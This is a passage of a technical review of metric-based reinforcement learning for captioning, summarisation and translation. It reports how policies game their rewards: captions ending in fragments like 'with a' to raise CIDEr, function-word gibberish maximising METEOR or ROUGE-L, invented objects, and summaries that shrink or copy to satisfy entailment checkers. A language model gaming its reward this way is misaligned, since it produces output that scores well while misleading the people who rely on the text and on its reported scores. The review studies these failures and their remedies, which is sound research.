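To see why a policy trained on BLEU would stop before the noun, suppose the reference is "a man standing in a kitchen with a dog" and the policy recognises the man and the kitchen but not the dog.

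| Caption | BLEU-4 | BLEU-4 with the end token counted |
|---|---|---|
| a man standing in a kitchen | 0.607 | 0.548 |
| a man standing in a kitchen with a | 0.882 | 0.796 |
| a man standing in a kitchen with a knife | 0.863 | 0.783 |
| a man standing in a kitchen with a dog | 1 | 1 |

Many captions contain "with a", so adding it is fairly safe. Naming the wrong object lowers the score more than leaving the phrase unfinished. If the choice is between "dog" and "knife", the policy should name an object only if its chance of choosing "dog" is above 14%.

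Counting the end token lowers this threshold to 6%, because "a" followed by the end token matches nothing in the reference. The fragment still scores higher under BLEU than a caption with the wrong noun. CIDEr, which gives rare n-grams the most weight, should penalise the fragment more heavily because hardly any human caption ends in "a".

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, trained captioners on MSCOCO with SCST, using CIDEr as the reward. Of the captions from their simpler model, 46.4% ended in incomplete phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a", compared with none from the cross-entropy version. One caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", had a CIDEr score of 160.1, far above the average.

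They then removed the bad endings and rescored the captions. The table shows the results for their attention model and for two remedies that restrict which words the policy may sample during training.

| Training | CIDEr | METEOR | Bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.1 | 24.8 | 0% |
| SCST | 105.7 | 25.2 | 43.7% |
| SCST, bad endings removed | 100.8 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Only word sequences from the training captions | 102.0 | 25.6 | 0% |
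| Only words a language model finds plausible | 105.9 | 25.4 | 0% |

Removing the endings erased 4.9 of the 10.6 CIDEr points that SCST had gained over cross-entropy, and 5.7 of 12.0 for the simpler model. Nearly half of the apparent improvement therefore came from meaningless fragments. Without the fragments, METEOR fell below its cross-entropy level in both models.

The first remedy lets the policy choose a word only if that word and the previous three form a sequence that occurs at least five times in the training captions. This leaves an average of 56 permitted words instead of more than 9,000. The second remedy excludes words to which a small language model, trained on the same captions, assigns too little probability. This remedy matched the full SCST score on the ordinary test images without any bad endings, so a high CIDEr score doesn't require fragments. But on the official MSCOCO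 server, it scored 104.3, while SCST scored 109.3 and had bad endings in 72.7% of its captions.

Ten volunteers compared captions from SCST and from the four-word rule for 200 images. They preferred the rule's captions in 400 votes and the SCST captions in 251, and rated the two equal in 349. The restriction alone may not explain this preference, because Guo and colleagues also sampled ten captions per image and trained only on the best one, whereas ordinary SCST uses a single sample.

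The loophole also makes published scores hard to compare. In *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) found that leaving out the end token can raise CIDEr-D by up to 4.1 points through trivial fragments that make the captions worse, and that captioning papers often don't state whether the token was included. A lead of two or three CIDEr points over another group's captioner may therefore reflect only a different treatment of the token. Hu and colleagues' software tool, *SacreEOS*, produces a short signature that records the choice. Comparisons within one codebase, such as Luo's test of baselines, are safer as long as both versions treat the token the same way.

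SCST doesn't necessarily make captions less fluent once faulty endings are fixed. *Compare and Reweight* (2020) reports that training on CIDEr improves fluency but leads to generic wording. In its experiments, SCST captions had higher CIDEr scores than cross-entropy captions but were less useful for finding the right image among others. A caption such as "a man riding a wave" reads well but fits hundreds of surfing photographs.

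### Stories made of function words

Longer texts with more varied references make it easier for a policy to exploit a metric. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a model to tell a short story about five photographs. The dataset had five human stories for each set of photographs, and the stories often had little in common. The researchers started from a cross-entropy model and trained four versions with policy gradients, each on a different metric. BLEU-1 in the table counts only single-word matches.

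| Training | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| On BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| On METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| On ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| On CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

Training on METEOR raised the METEOR score by 5.4 points but made the text unreadable. One story begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and continues with variations of "They were to be in the". A larger share of the generated words matched the human stories than before, but the BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 scores imply that the share of matching four-word sequences fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Such text scores well on METEOR because the metric weights recall heavily and words like "the" and "to" occur in almost every story. METEOR's penalty for scattered matches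 was too weak to prevent this.

The model trained on ROUGE-L wrote the string "we the was a . and to the" over and over. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a list of common words in a plausible order shares a long subsequence with almost any story. The model's BLEU-4 score fell to zero because BLEU-4 requires four matching words in a row.

Training on BLEU or CIDEr left the scores almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that many sensible stories scored close to zero on both metrics because they rarely repeated a reference's exact phrases. If nearly all samples get the same low reward, their advantages are small and the policy learns little. The absence of gibberish is therefore weak evidence that BLEU and CIDEr are safe rewards for stories.

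Human judgements of these two models were inconsistent. In one test, workers saw two stories, one written by a human and one by a machine, and had to pick the human's. They wrongly chose the machine's story 22.4% of the time for the cross-entropy model, 23.4% for the BLEU-trained model and 13.8% for the CIDEr-trained model. By this measure, training on CIDEr made the stories less convincing, although it barely changed the metric scores.

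In another test, workers compared each model's stories with those of a model trained on a learned reward and judged which were more expressive, a category that included grammar and coherence. The BLEU- and CIDEr-trained models each won about 26% of these comparisons, and the cross-entropy model won 19%. Each test used 150 stories and five workers per story. The results don't firmly establish whether CIDEr training harmed the writing, but the model trained on the learned reward clearly produced better stories than the other three. Its metric scores were almost the same as the cross-entropy model's, so the metrics did not reflect a difference that readers saw easily.

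### When the score rises and readers don't notice

Translation offers fewer chances for such exploits because the source sentence fixes most of the content. Google's researchers also combined the reward with cross-entropy, as Paulus and colleagues later did for summaries. Their translations stayed readable, but people who read them saw little benefit from the reward.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports that policy-gradient training raised the English–French BLEU score of a combination of eight models by 0.81, to 41.16. Raters then compared four translations of each of 500 sentences side by side: one from the older phrase-based system, one each from the neural system before and after policy-gradient training, and one by a human. The training hardly changed their impression of quality.

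The Google team suggested three possible reasons: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 points may be too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not reflect what raters value. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The size of the gain probably matters, since both judges of minimum risk training clearly preferred it for Chinese sentences, where BLEU had risen by more than six points. Many of the translation gains in the previous section were below one point, so readers might not notice them either.

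For captions, the choice of metric can determine whether people prefer the result. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) describes a policy-gradient method that worked with various caption metrics, most of which agreed poorly with human judgement. The proposed reward, SPIDEr, adds CIDEr and SPICE. SPICE rewards correct content but depends little on grammar, while CIDEr rewards familiar word sequences. Human raters preferred the captions from SPIDEr training.

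This result supports combining metrics that have different weaknesses. Rennie and colleagues had found no overall benefit from training on several metrics at once, but their metrics all count matching words or word sequences, and they judged the result by the same metrics. A combination still keeps any loophole that none of its metrics penalises. A trailing "with a" names no object for SPICE to penalise, so SPIDEr still depends on how the CIDEr part treats the end token.

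### Keeping the reward away from the wording

A more radical remedy is to use the reward to train the choice of content but not the wording. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) divided summarisation between two networks. An extractor picks sentences from the article one at a time, and a rewriter shortens and paraphrases each one. Both start with supervised training, and policy-gradient training then updates only the extractor.

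For each sentence it chooses, the extractor receives a reward equal to the ROUGE-L F1 score of the rewritten version against the corresponding reference sentence. Stopping earns the ROUGE-1 F1 score of the whole summary, and any sentence beyond the number in the reference earns nothing, so the extractor has little incentive to select too many. A critic provides the baseline. The extractor can't add "the" or "with a" to a summary, because it can only choose whole sentences or stop.

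On CNN and Daily Mail articles, this training raised ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04 and ROUGE-L from 36.04 to 37.59. METEOR, which wasn't part of the reward, rose from 19.39 to 21.00. An extra step that chooses among several rewritings to avoid repetition raised ROUGE-1 to 40.88. On the version of the dataset that Paulus and colleagues used, the full system scored 39.66 on ROUGE-1 and 37.34 on ROUGE-L, close to the mixed model's 39.87 and 36.90 and below unrestricted SCST's 41.16 and 39.08.

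Chen and Bansal evaluated their system's summaries of 100 articles. For each article, three people compared the summary with one from an earlier system, which See and colleagues had trained without policy gradients.

| | Chen and Bansal better | Earlier system better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 137 | 120 | 43 |
| Readability | 133 | 128 | 39 |

The five-vote lead in readability is within the range of chance. Still, the result suggests that the summaries remained about as readable as those of an ordinary supervised system, in contrast to the steep drop that Paulus and colleagues measured after SCST. Chen and Bansal didn't ask people to compare their system before and after policy-gradient training, which would have tested the remedy more directly. The argument that the reward can't damage the wording rests mainly on the system's design, in which the network that writes the words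 never receives the reward.

The drawback is that the rewriter can't learn from the metric. In preliminary experiments, Chen and Bansal also trained the rewriter with policy gradients, but this didn't improve ROUGE. They suspected that rewarding sentences separately made the rewriter more likely to repeat content across sentences.

### Do current models fall into the same traps?

Today's generators start from large pretrained language models, and their training often includes a KL penalty that keeps them close to the starting policy. Both should make gibberish less likely. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, used GRPO to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters to summarise several news articles at once. One version learned from the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, together with a reward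 for keeping to a target length:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\,L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{summary}}\,|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

Li and colleagues added a reward for matching the target length because summaries in their first trials grew to as much as five times that length. A summary of the target length scores 1, one 20% too long scores 0.82, and one five times the target length scores 0.02. So excessive length is still a problem, although language models also ignore length instructions without training on ROUGE.

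The table shows how often each version produced very long, repetitive output, such as texts of more than 2,500 tokens. Multi-News contains news articles, and Multi-XScience contains abstracts of scientific papers.

| Training | Multi-News | Multi-XScience |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1.37% | 0.04% |
| Cross-entropy | 3.92% | 3.14% |
| GRPO on ROUGE and length | 0.52% | 0.02% |

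Cross-entropy training was less reliable than GRPO at producing readable text. Some of its summaries repeated a sentence or a list of citations until they reached the length limit. GRPO trained the policy on its own output and lowered the reward when a summary ran on, so it discouraged overlong text in a way that cross-entropy doesn't.

These figures count runaway outputs, not the small fragments that spoiled the summaries in 2017. The ROUGE-trained model may also have had little opportunity to exploit its reward, since its mean ROUGE score on Multi-News was 21.6, above the original model's 14.3 but below the cross-entropy version's 23.2. In the 2017 experiment, SCST pushed ROUGE well above the cross-entropy level. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare several other versions, but asked it about topics, not writing. The section "Are BLEU and ROUGE good enough rewards beside learned ones?"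 covers human and model judgements of BLEU-trained language models.

Captioning models remain sensitive to the end token. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, fine-tuned three pretrained image-and-language models to write longer captions by making the end token less likely, with no metric as the reward. GPT-4 rated the captions' coherence from 1 to 5. On one set of detailed images, captions from a model built on the language model FlanT5 grew from 10 to 37 words, and their coherence rose from 2.91 to 3.45. With OPT as the language model, captions grew from 12 to 31 words, but their coherence fell from 3.24 to 2.54.

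Forbidding the end token only at decoding time worked much worse, with coherence ratings between 1.33 and 2.17 across all models and datasets. So with training, a pretrained model can fill extra length with sensible phrases, but the result depends on the language model. Higher learning rates led to degenerate text.

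## Does the text stay faithful to its source?

A well-written text can still be false, like the smooth but wrong summary about Jenson Button in the experiment by Paulus and colleagues. A text is faithful if it says only what its source supports. An overlap metric can't measure this because it compares the output with the reference, not the source. Writing "dog" for "cat" therefore lowers ROUGE-L no more than writing "a" for "the".

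Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, give an example from chest X-ray reports. In the reference summary, the radiologist reports a pneumothorax (air around the lung) and continuing fluid around both lungs. A machine summary that begins "no pneumothorax is observed" but otherwise copies the reference has a ROUGE-L score of 0.77, while a correct but wordier summary scores 0.44.

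An invented detail can even raise the score. In the earlier example of the man, the kitchen and the dog, adding "with a knife" to the true but incomplete caption raised its BLEU score from 0.607 to 0.863.

### Objects that aren't in the image

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured how often captioners mention things that aren't there. Their metric, CHAIR, has two versions:

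$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one such object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a caption says that a woman is talking on a phone while sitting on a bench, but the image shows no bench. One of the caption's three objects is invented, so its per-object CHAIR score is 1/3 and its per-sentence score is 1. CHAIR counts an object as present if it appears in the image's object labels or in any reference caption. It covers only 80 kinds of object and ignores wrong colours, numbers and actions.

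The table shows five captioners on the MSCOCO test images, before and after SCST with CIDEr as the reward. All captions come from beam search. FC is Rennie and colleagues' simplest model, and Att2In is their attention model. TopDown-BB is a version of TopDown that attends to detected objects.

| Captioner | CIDEr | Captions with an invented object (%) | Invented objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7 → 17.7 | 12.6 → 12.9 |
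| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4 → 14.4 | 11.0 → 10.1 |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8 → 12.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4 → 13.6 | 6.1 → 8.8 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 6.9 |

CIDEr rose for all five models. The three attention models also invented more objects, while LRCN barely changed and FC invented slightly fewer. With 5,000 test images, a difference of about one point could be due to chance, but TopDown's 5.2-point increase is far too large for that.

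Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. They prevented TopDown from naming absent objects and compared its captions with the unrestricted ones. For a picture of a bed, the unrestricted caption mentioned a cat that wasn't there and scored 69.7 on CIDEr, while the restricted caption, "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it", scored 52.5. This is a selected example, but the correlation between a caption's CIDEr score and the absence of invented objects was also weak, at 0.26 for FC and 0.19 for TopDown.

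Many of the errors seem to come from common word patterns. Invented objects appeared on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption, often after a phrase that commonly precedes them. For example, "sitting on top of a" tends to be followed by "table" whether or not the image contains one. Such phrases are also common in the references, so using them is a fairly safe way to raise the CIDEr score.

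The decoding method also affects how often captioners invent objects. With greedy decoding, 10.8% of the captions from the SCST version of Att2In contained an invented object, the same share as for the cross-entropy version with beam search. Cross-entropy captioners invented more objects when the beam was smaller, so if both versions had used greedy decoding, the SCST version probably wouldn't have done worse.

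Another result suggests that the invented objects come from the reward rather than from training on whole captions. In adversarial training, a second network learns to tell machine captions from human ones, and the captioner learns to write captions that the second network classifies as human. This lowered the share of captions with invented objects from 10.7% to 8.2%, although CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3.

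In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) repeated the comparison with greedy decoding. They used UpDown, which has the same design as TopDown-BB, and a Transformer-based captioner called AoA. They also trained versions that receive a list of object labels along with the image.

| Captioner | CIDEr | Captions with an invented object (%) | Invented objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
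| UpDown | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 7.7 |
| UpDown with labels | 112.7 → 124.7 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.1 → 3.7 |
| AoA | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1 → 9.6 | 6.2 → 6.1 |
| AoA with labels | 110.0 → 119.6 | 7.1 → 7.8 | 4.4 → 4.8 |

Biten and colleagues' results are mixed, although they concluded that self-critical training makes captioners hallucinate more. UpDown with labels hallucinated less after SCST, as did three more versions of it trained on captions with swapped objects. For plain AoA, the two versions of CHAIR moved in opposite directions. The plain UpDown result is the most useful replication, since its increase of 1.8 points is close to the 2.1 points for TopDown-BB in 2018. Giving UpDown the labels reduced hallucination by more than SCST increased it, so better information about the image matters at least as much as the training method.

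### Translations that have nothing to do with the source

In translation, training on BLEU has reduced hallucination. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained Transformers to translate German medical texts and tested them on computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. Two native German speakers rated 500 translations per system. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source.

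Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations from 33% to 26% for the stronger of two starting models and from 35% to 29% for the other, and both reductions were statistically significant. The training used four sampled translations per sentence and smoothed BLEU as the score. On medical texts, only 1–2% of translations were hallucinations before this training, and BLEU didn't improve.

For "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him"), the cross-entropy model wrote "Do not pass it", and the model after minimum risk training wrote "We have found it". Some of the reduction in hallucination is less impressive. A Koran verse warning against those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines" before the training and "Do not apply to dleugner" after it. A rater marked the second version as less fluent because it garbles the German word for "deniers", but Wang and Sennrich still considered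 it better than a complete hallucination because it is at least an attempt to translate the sentence.

Their explanation was exposure bias, in which a model trained with cross-entropy learns to rely on the words already written. Given an unfamiliar text, it may start the translation badly, for example with "Do not", and then continue with a stock phrase from medical leaflets. Minimum risk training also samples translations with bad beginnings. Those that return to the source content score higher on BLEU than those that drift further away, so the model can learn to recover.

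They tested this by comparing the probabilities the models gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. The cross-entropy model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, it gave both about the same probability per word. Minimum risk training widened the gap at later positions. It also reduced hallucinations with very wide beams, which are more likely to keep a hallucination whose first words are improbable. With a beam of 50, hallucinations fell from 39% to 32% for the stronger model.

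Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) found more direct evidence in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, using a method that measures the relative contributions of the source and the words already written to each predicted word. When they gave English–French models an unrelated sentence as the prefix, the model trained with minimum risk relied more on the source than any other model they tested.

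Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during cross-entropy training also made a model rely more on the source. That model never trained on BLEU, so part of the benefit seems to come from practice with imperfect prefixes rather than from the reward. These results make exposure bias a stronger reason to give up cross-entropy when a system has to translate unfamiliar kinds of text, though on its own it looked like a weak reason in the first section.

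The findings on captions and translations are compatible because the errors differ in size. A translation about driving shares almost nothing with a reference about religion, so its BLEU score is very low. A caption that mentions a cat not in the image may match the references in all its other words and still score well. Training on an overlap metric can therefore discourage texts that are wrong throughout while tolerating, or even encouraging, a single false detail.

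### Checking facts against the reference

A more direct approach is to make correctness part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues did this for a model that summarizes the detailed findings of a chest X-ray. A rule-based program extracts from both the model's summary and the radiologist's whether conditions such as pneumonia are present. The reward is the share of conditions on which the two summaries agree. Zhang and colleagues trained the model with SCST and kept some cross-entropy in the loss.

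The table gives results for reports from two hospitals. Factual F1 combines precision and recall for each condition and averages over the conditions.

| Training | Stanford, ROUGE-L | Stanford, factual F1 | Rhode Island, ROUGE-L | Rhode Island, factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Fact reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
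| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The fact reward raised factual F1 the most, but training on ROUGE-L alone achieved about two thirds or more of that gain. This may be because the cross-entropy model overused the stock sentence "no significant interval change", which appeared in 34% of its summaries, compared with 17% of radiologists' summaries and 24% of those from the model trained with both rewards. When the reference lists specific findings, this sentence scores badly on ROUGE as well as on facts. So training on an overlap metric can improve factual content if the main fault is leaving facts out.

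Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 reports without knowing their origin. On factual correctness and completeness, they preferred the model trained with both ROUGE and a fact reward in 31% of comparisons and the cross-entropy model in 14%. On fluency, they preferred the model trained with both rewards in only 7% and the cross-entropy model in 33%. They didn't judge the model trained on ROUGE alone, so these ratings don't show how much the fact reward added.

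The fact reward can be high even when a summary omits a patient's condition. If a patient has one of ten conditions, a summary that mentions none of them still agrees with the reference on nine and earns 0.9. Training doesn't seem to have encouraged such omissions, since factual F1, which penalises them, rose. The extraction program checks only whether a condition is present, so other errors, such as a wrong adjective, don't affect the reward.

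General news has no short list of facts to check. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used an entailment classifier instead, a network that estimates whether one text follows from another. They averaged its probabilities over the sentences of the generated summary and multiplied the result by a length factor:

$$r = \frac{\text{length of summary}}{\text{length of reference}} \times \text{mean probability of entailment}$$

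The factor keeps very short sentences, which are easy to support, from earning high rewards. But it has no upper limit, so it doubles the reward of a summary twice as long as the reference.

The classifier scored each sentence against the reference summary, because using the whole article as the premise worked less well. A true statement from the article therefore receives little reward if the reference leaves it out. The classifier was also right only 74.5% of the time on a standard test.

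Training on this reward raised the average entailment score from 27.2% to 29.0%, but training on ROUGE-L had raised it to 28.2%. In a human evaluation of 100 summaries, a model trained on entailment and a weighted form of ROUGE beat an earlier system on relevance by 55 to 34. The raters' instructions for relevance combined importance, correctness and lack of repetition, so this result alone is weak evidence about faithfulness.

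### Checking summaries against the article

By 2023, larger entailment models could judge a summary against the article itself. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a checker with 11 billion parameters and combined its verdict with a KL penalty:

$$R(x, y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) \;-\; \alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

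Here *x* is the article, *y* the summary and *p*₀ the starting policy. They trained with an actor-critic method on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each reference summary is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset's creators removed from the source, so it often contains details that the rest of the article doesn't mention.

Three people rated each of 100 summaries per model. The table shows how often they found a summary fully supported by the article and how often they thought it captured the important points. The checker's column shows the share of test summaries it accepted. The weak-penalty version used α = 0.1 and the strong-penalty version α = 0.2, with a lower sampling temperature.

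| Summaries | Checker accepts (%) | Raters: supported (%) | Raters: important points (%) | ROUGE-L | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 37.6 | 21.7 |
| Cross-entropy, unsupported references removed | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 36.2 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, strong penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weak penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 34.8 | 17.7 |
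| Human references | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | – | – |

The entailment reward more than doubled the share of summaries that people found supported by the source. Using the same checker to remove bad references from the training data helped much less. This is the strongest evidence here from human judgments that a policy gradient can improve faithfulness. Training on ROUGE with this dataset would reward imitating unsupported details, because people found only 23.6% of the references themselves supported. The most faithful model also had the lowest ROUGE-L score.

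The checker accepted 94.7% of the best model's summaries, while people accepted 56.6%. Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries that most raters had rejected. In 28 of them the problem was a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, but the article didn't mention this. The checker had accepted most of these, perhaps because it relied on its own background knowledge, and a policy can't learn to avoid errors that its checker misses.

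However, the checker's figure (63.9%) and the raters' (27.3%) were almost as far apart before training. So the policy doesn't seem to have improved its score mainly by exploiting the checker's errors.

### Shorter, vaguer or copied

A summarizer can avoid false statements by saying less. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 cases in which the checker's verdict changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases, the new summary had dropped a detail, such as why the police had arrested someone. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. The average length also fell by four words under the weak penalty.

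This was mostly an improvement for the largest model, since raters found that its summaries covered the important points more often than before. But a model with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries half as long as the references. Larger models didn't do this under the same settings. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting policy gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, which makes the KL penalty more effective.

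A summarizer can also score well with a faithfulness checker by copying, because a sentence taken from the article is almost always supported by it. *FEQA* (2020) found that factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences moved further from the source's wording. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues therefore compared summarizers with control systems that copied as much. Several recent methods for improving faithfulness failed to beat these controls consistently, so part of their apparent progress came from copying. Ladhak and colleagues also trained a system to choose among candidate summaries. It was more faithful than its baseline and copied less, so greater faithfulness doesn't always require more copying. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) still cites this work for the link between abstraction and unfaithfulness.

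The share of words in the entailment-trained summaries that also occur in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%. But a measure similar to the average length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words, so the policy wasn't copying whole sentences. A smaller model from a competing method scored higher on this measure (1.21), yet raters found only 28.3% of its summaries supported. Copying alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although Roit and colleagues didn't compare their model with a control that copied as much.

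### Claims and citations in 2025 and 2026

Later rewards also measure what the text leaves out, to discourage short or vague texts. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter language model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o divides the conversation and the note into individual claims. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note covers. The reward is their F1 score multiplied by ten.

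If a conversation contains 20 claims and the note makes a single claim, which is one of those 20, precision is 1 but recall is 0.05, so F1 is 0.095. A reward based on entailment alone could give this note the maximum score. The method needs no human-written notes because it scores each note against the conversation.

| Test data | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | None beyond the original model | 84.4 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
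| | GRPO on claims | 89.9 | 69.2 | 78.2 |
| ACI-Bench, not used in training | None beyond the original model | 88.6 | 65.2 | 75.3 |
| | GRPO on claims | 90.8 | 69.7 | 78.8 |

Precision and recall rose together, so the model didn't become more accurate by writing less. But the tool that supplied the reward also produced these scores, so they would rise even if the policy had learned to exploit that tool's mistakes.

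Jhaveri and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 compare the notes from ACI-Bench. It chose the GRPO-trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and counted fewer unsupported statements in them. It chose the two models' notes about equally often for factuality, although the paper's abstract lists factuality as a criterion on which GRPO was preferred. No clinicians judged the notes, so this evidence is weaker than the radiology study's.

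A provenance reward trains a model to show where each statement comes from. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions from several documents and cite supporting sentences. The model also labels each citation to show whether the answer quotes the source, condenses it or draws an inference from it. After supervised training, they trained the model with GRPO on a weighted sum of two rewards. The content reward is the ROUGE-L score of each sentence against the most similar reference sentence, and the provenance reward is the F1 score of the citations against those in the reference answer.

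| Training | BLEU | Citation F1 | Language-model judge (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 41.8 | 50.5 | 2.62 |
| GRPO, both rewards | 42.2 | 51.2 | 3.14 |
| GRPO, provenance reward only | 24.6 | 60.3 | 2.71 |
| GRPO, content reward only | 11.9 | 24.7 | 2.20 |

With the provenance reward alone, the model produced the most accurate citations but much worse answers. The content reward alone made the answers even worse. This may be because the content reward is averaged over only the sentences the model writes. One sentence copied from the reference would earn the maximum reward even if the rest of the answer were missing, and BLEU's brevity penalty would then be severe. Wei and colleagues don't report the answer lengths needed to test this explanation.

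With both rewards, GRPO improved citation F1 by only 0.7 points over supervised training, though the judge's score rose by half a point. Three people rated 200 sampled cases for each system. Across systems, their scores correlated at 0.94 with the judge's, and the raters and the judge both ranked the full method first. The comparison was with other language models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO.

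The provenance reward checks whether the model's citations match those in the reference answer, not whether the cited sentence supports what the model wrote. Suppose the source and the reference both say "the cat sat on the mat", and the model writes "the dog sat on the mat" with the correct citation. If the two sentences pass a loose similarity threshold, the provenance reward is 1 and the content reward is still 0.833.

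## Are BLEU and ROUGE good enough rewards beside learned ones?

Entailment and claim rewards measure only faithfulness. Other researchers trained policies on reward models and other learned rewards for overall quality. A learned reward can score a good translation highly even if it shares few words with the reference, which BLEU and ROUGE can't do.

Any reward should match human judgments of the texts that existing systems already write. It should also keep matching human judgments while a policy trains to maximise it, which is harder because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring texts, some of which may be unlike anything people have rated.

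### Agreement on ordinary outputs

For *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues had experts rate 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. They compared each metric's ranking of the systems with the experts' ranking, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. ROUGE-1 reached 0.41 for relevance and 0.25 for coherence. ROUGE-L, which Paulus and colleagues had used as their reward, reached only 0.24 for relevance and 0.07 for coherence.

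Single summaries are harder to rank than whole systems. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, reused the human ratings from the 2017 experiment by Paulus and colleagues. ROUGE-L's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.13 for readability and 0.18 for relevance. But two of the three rated models were trained on ROUGE-L, so many of these summaries weren't typical model outputs.

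BLEU did much better on chatbot answers. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users ask a question and compare two models' answers. Other language models wrote the reference answers. The table shows how often each method picked the answer the user preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Agreement with users (%) |
|---|---|
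| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1 |
| BLEU, one reference by a very small model | 60.9 |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72 |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6 |

With 889 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so BLEU with five references came close to the reward models. The paper also gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. Agreement rose with the number of references, up to five. But the smaller reference sets included answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were 4.5 times as long as those being compared, and Claude's shorter answers were added only as the fourth reference. Part of the rise may therefore come from the references being more suitable rather than from their number.

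An answer that shares words with the reference can also share its facts and formatting. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The better answer scored 0.18 and the worse one 0.10, partly because the better one shared the reference's language headings and the figure 6.1 (billion). BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different.

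GRPO compares answers from a single policy, which tend to be more alike than answers from two different chatbots, so the 74.2% may overstate how well BLEU guides training.

### Learned rewards for summaries

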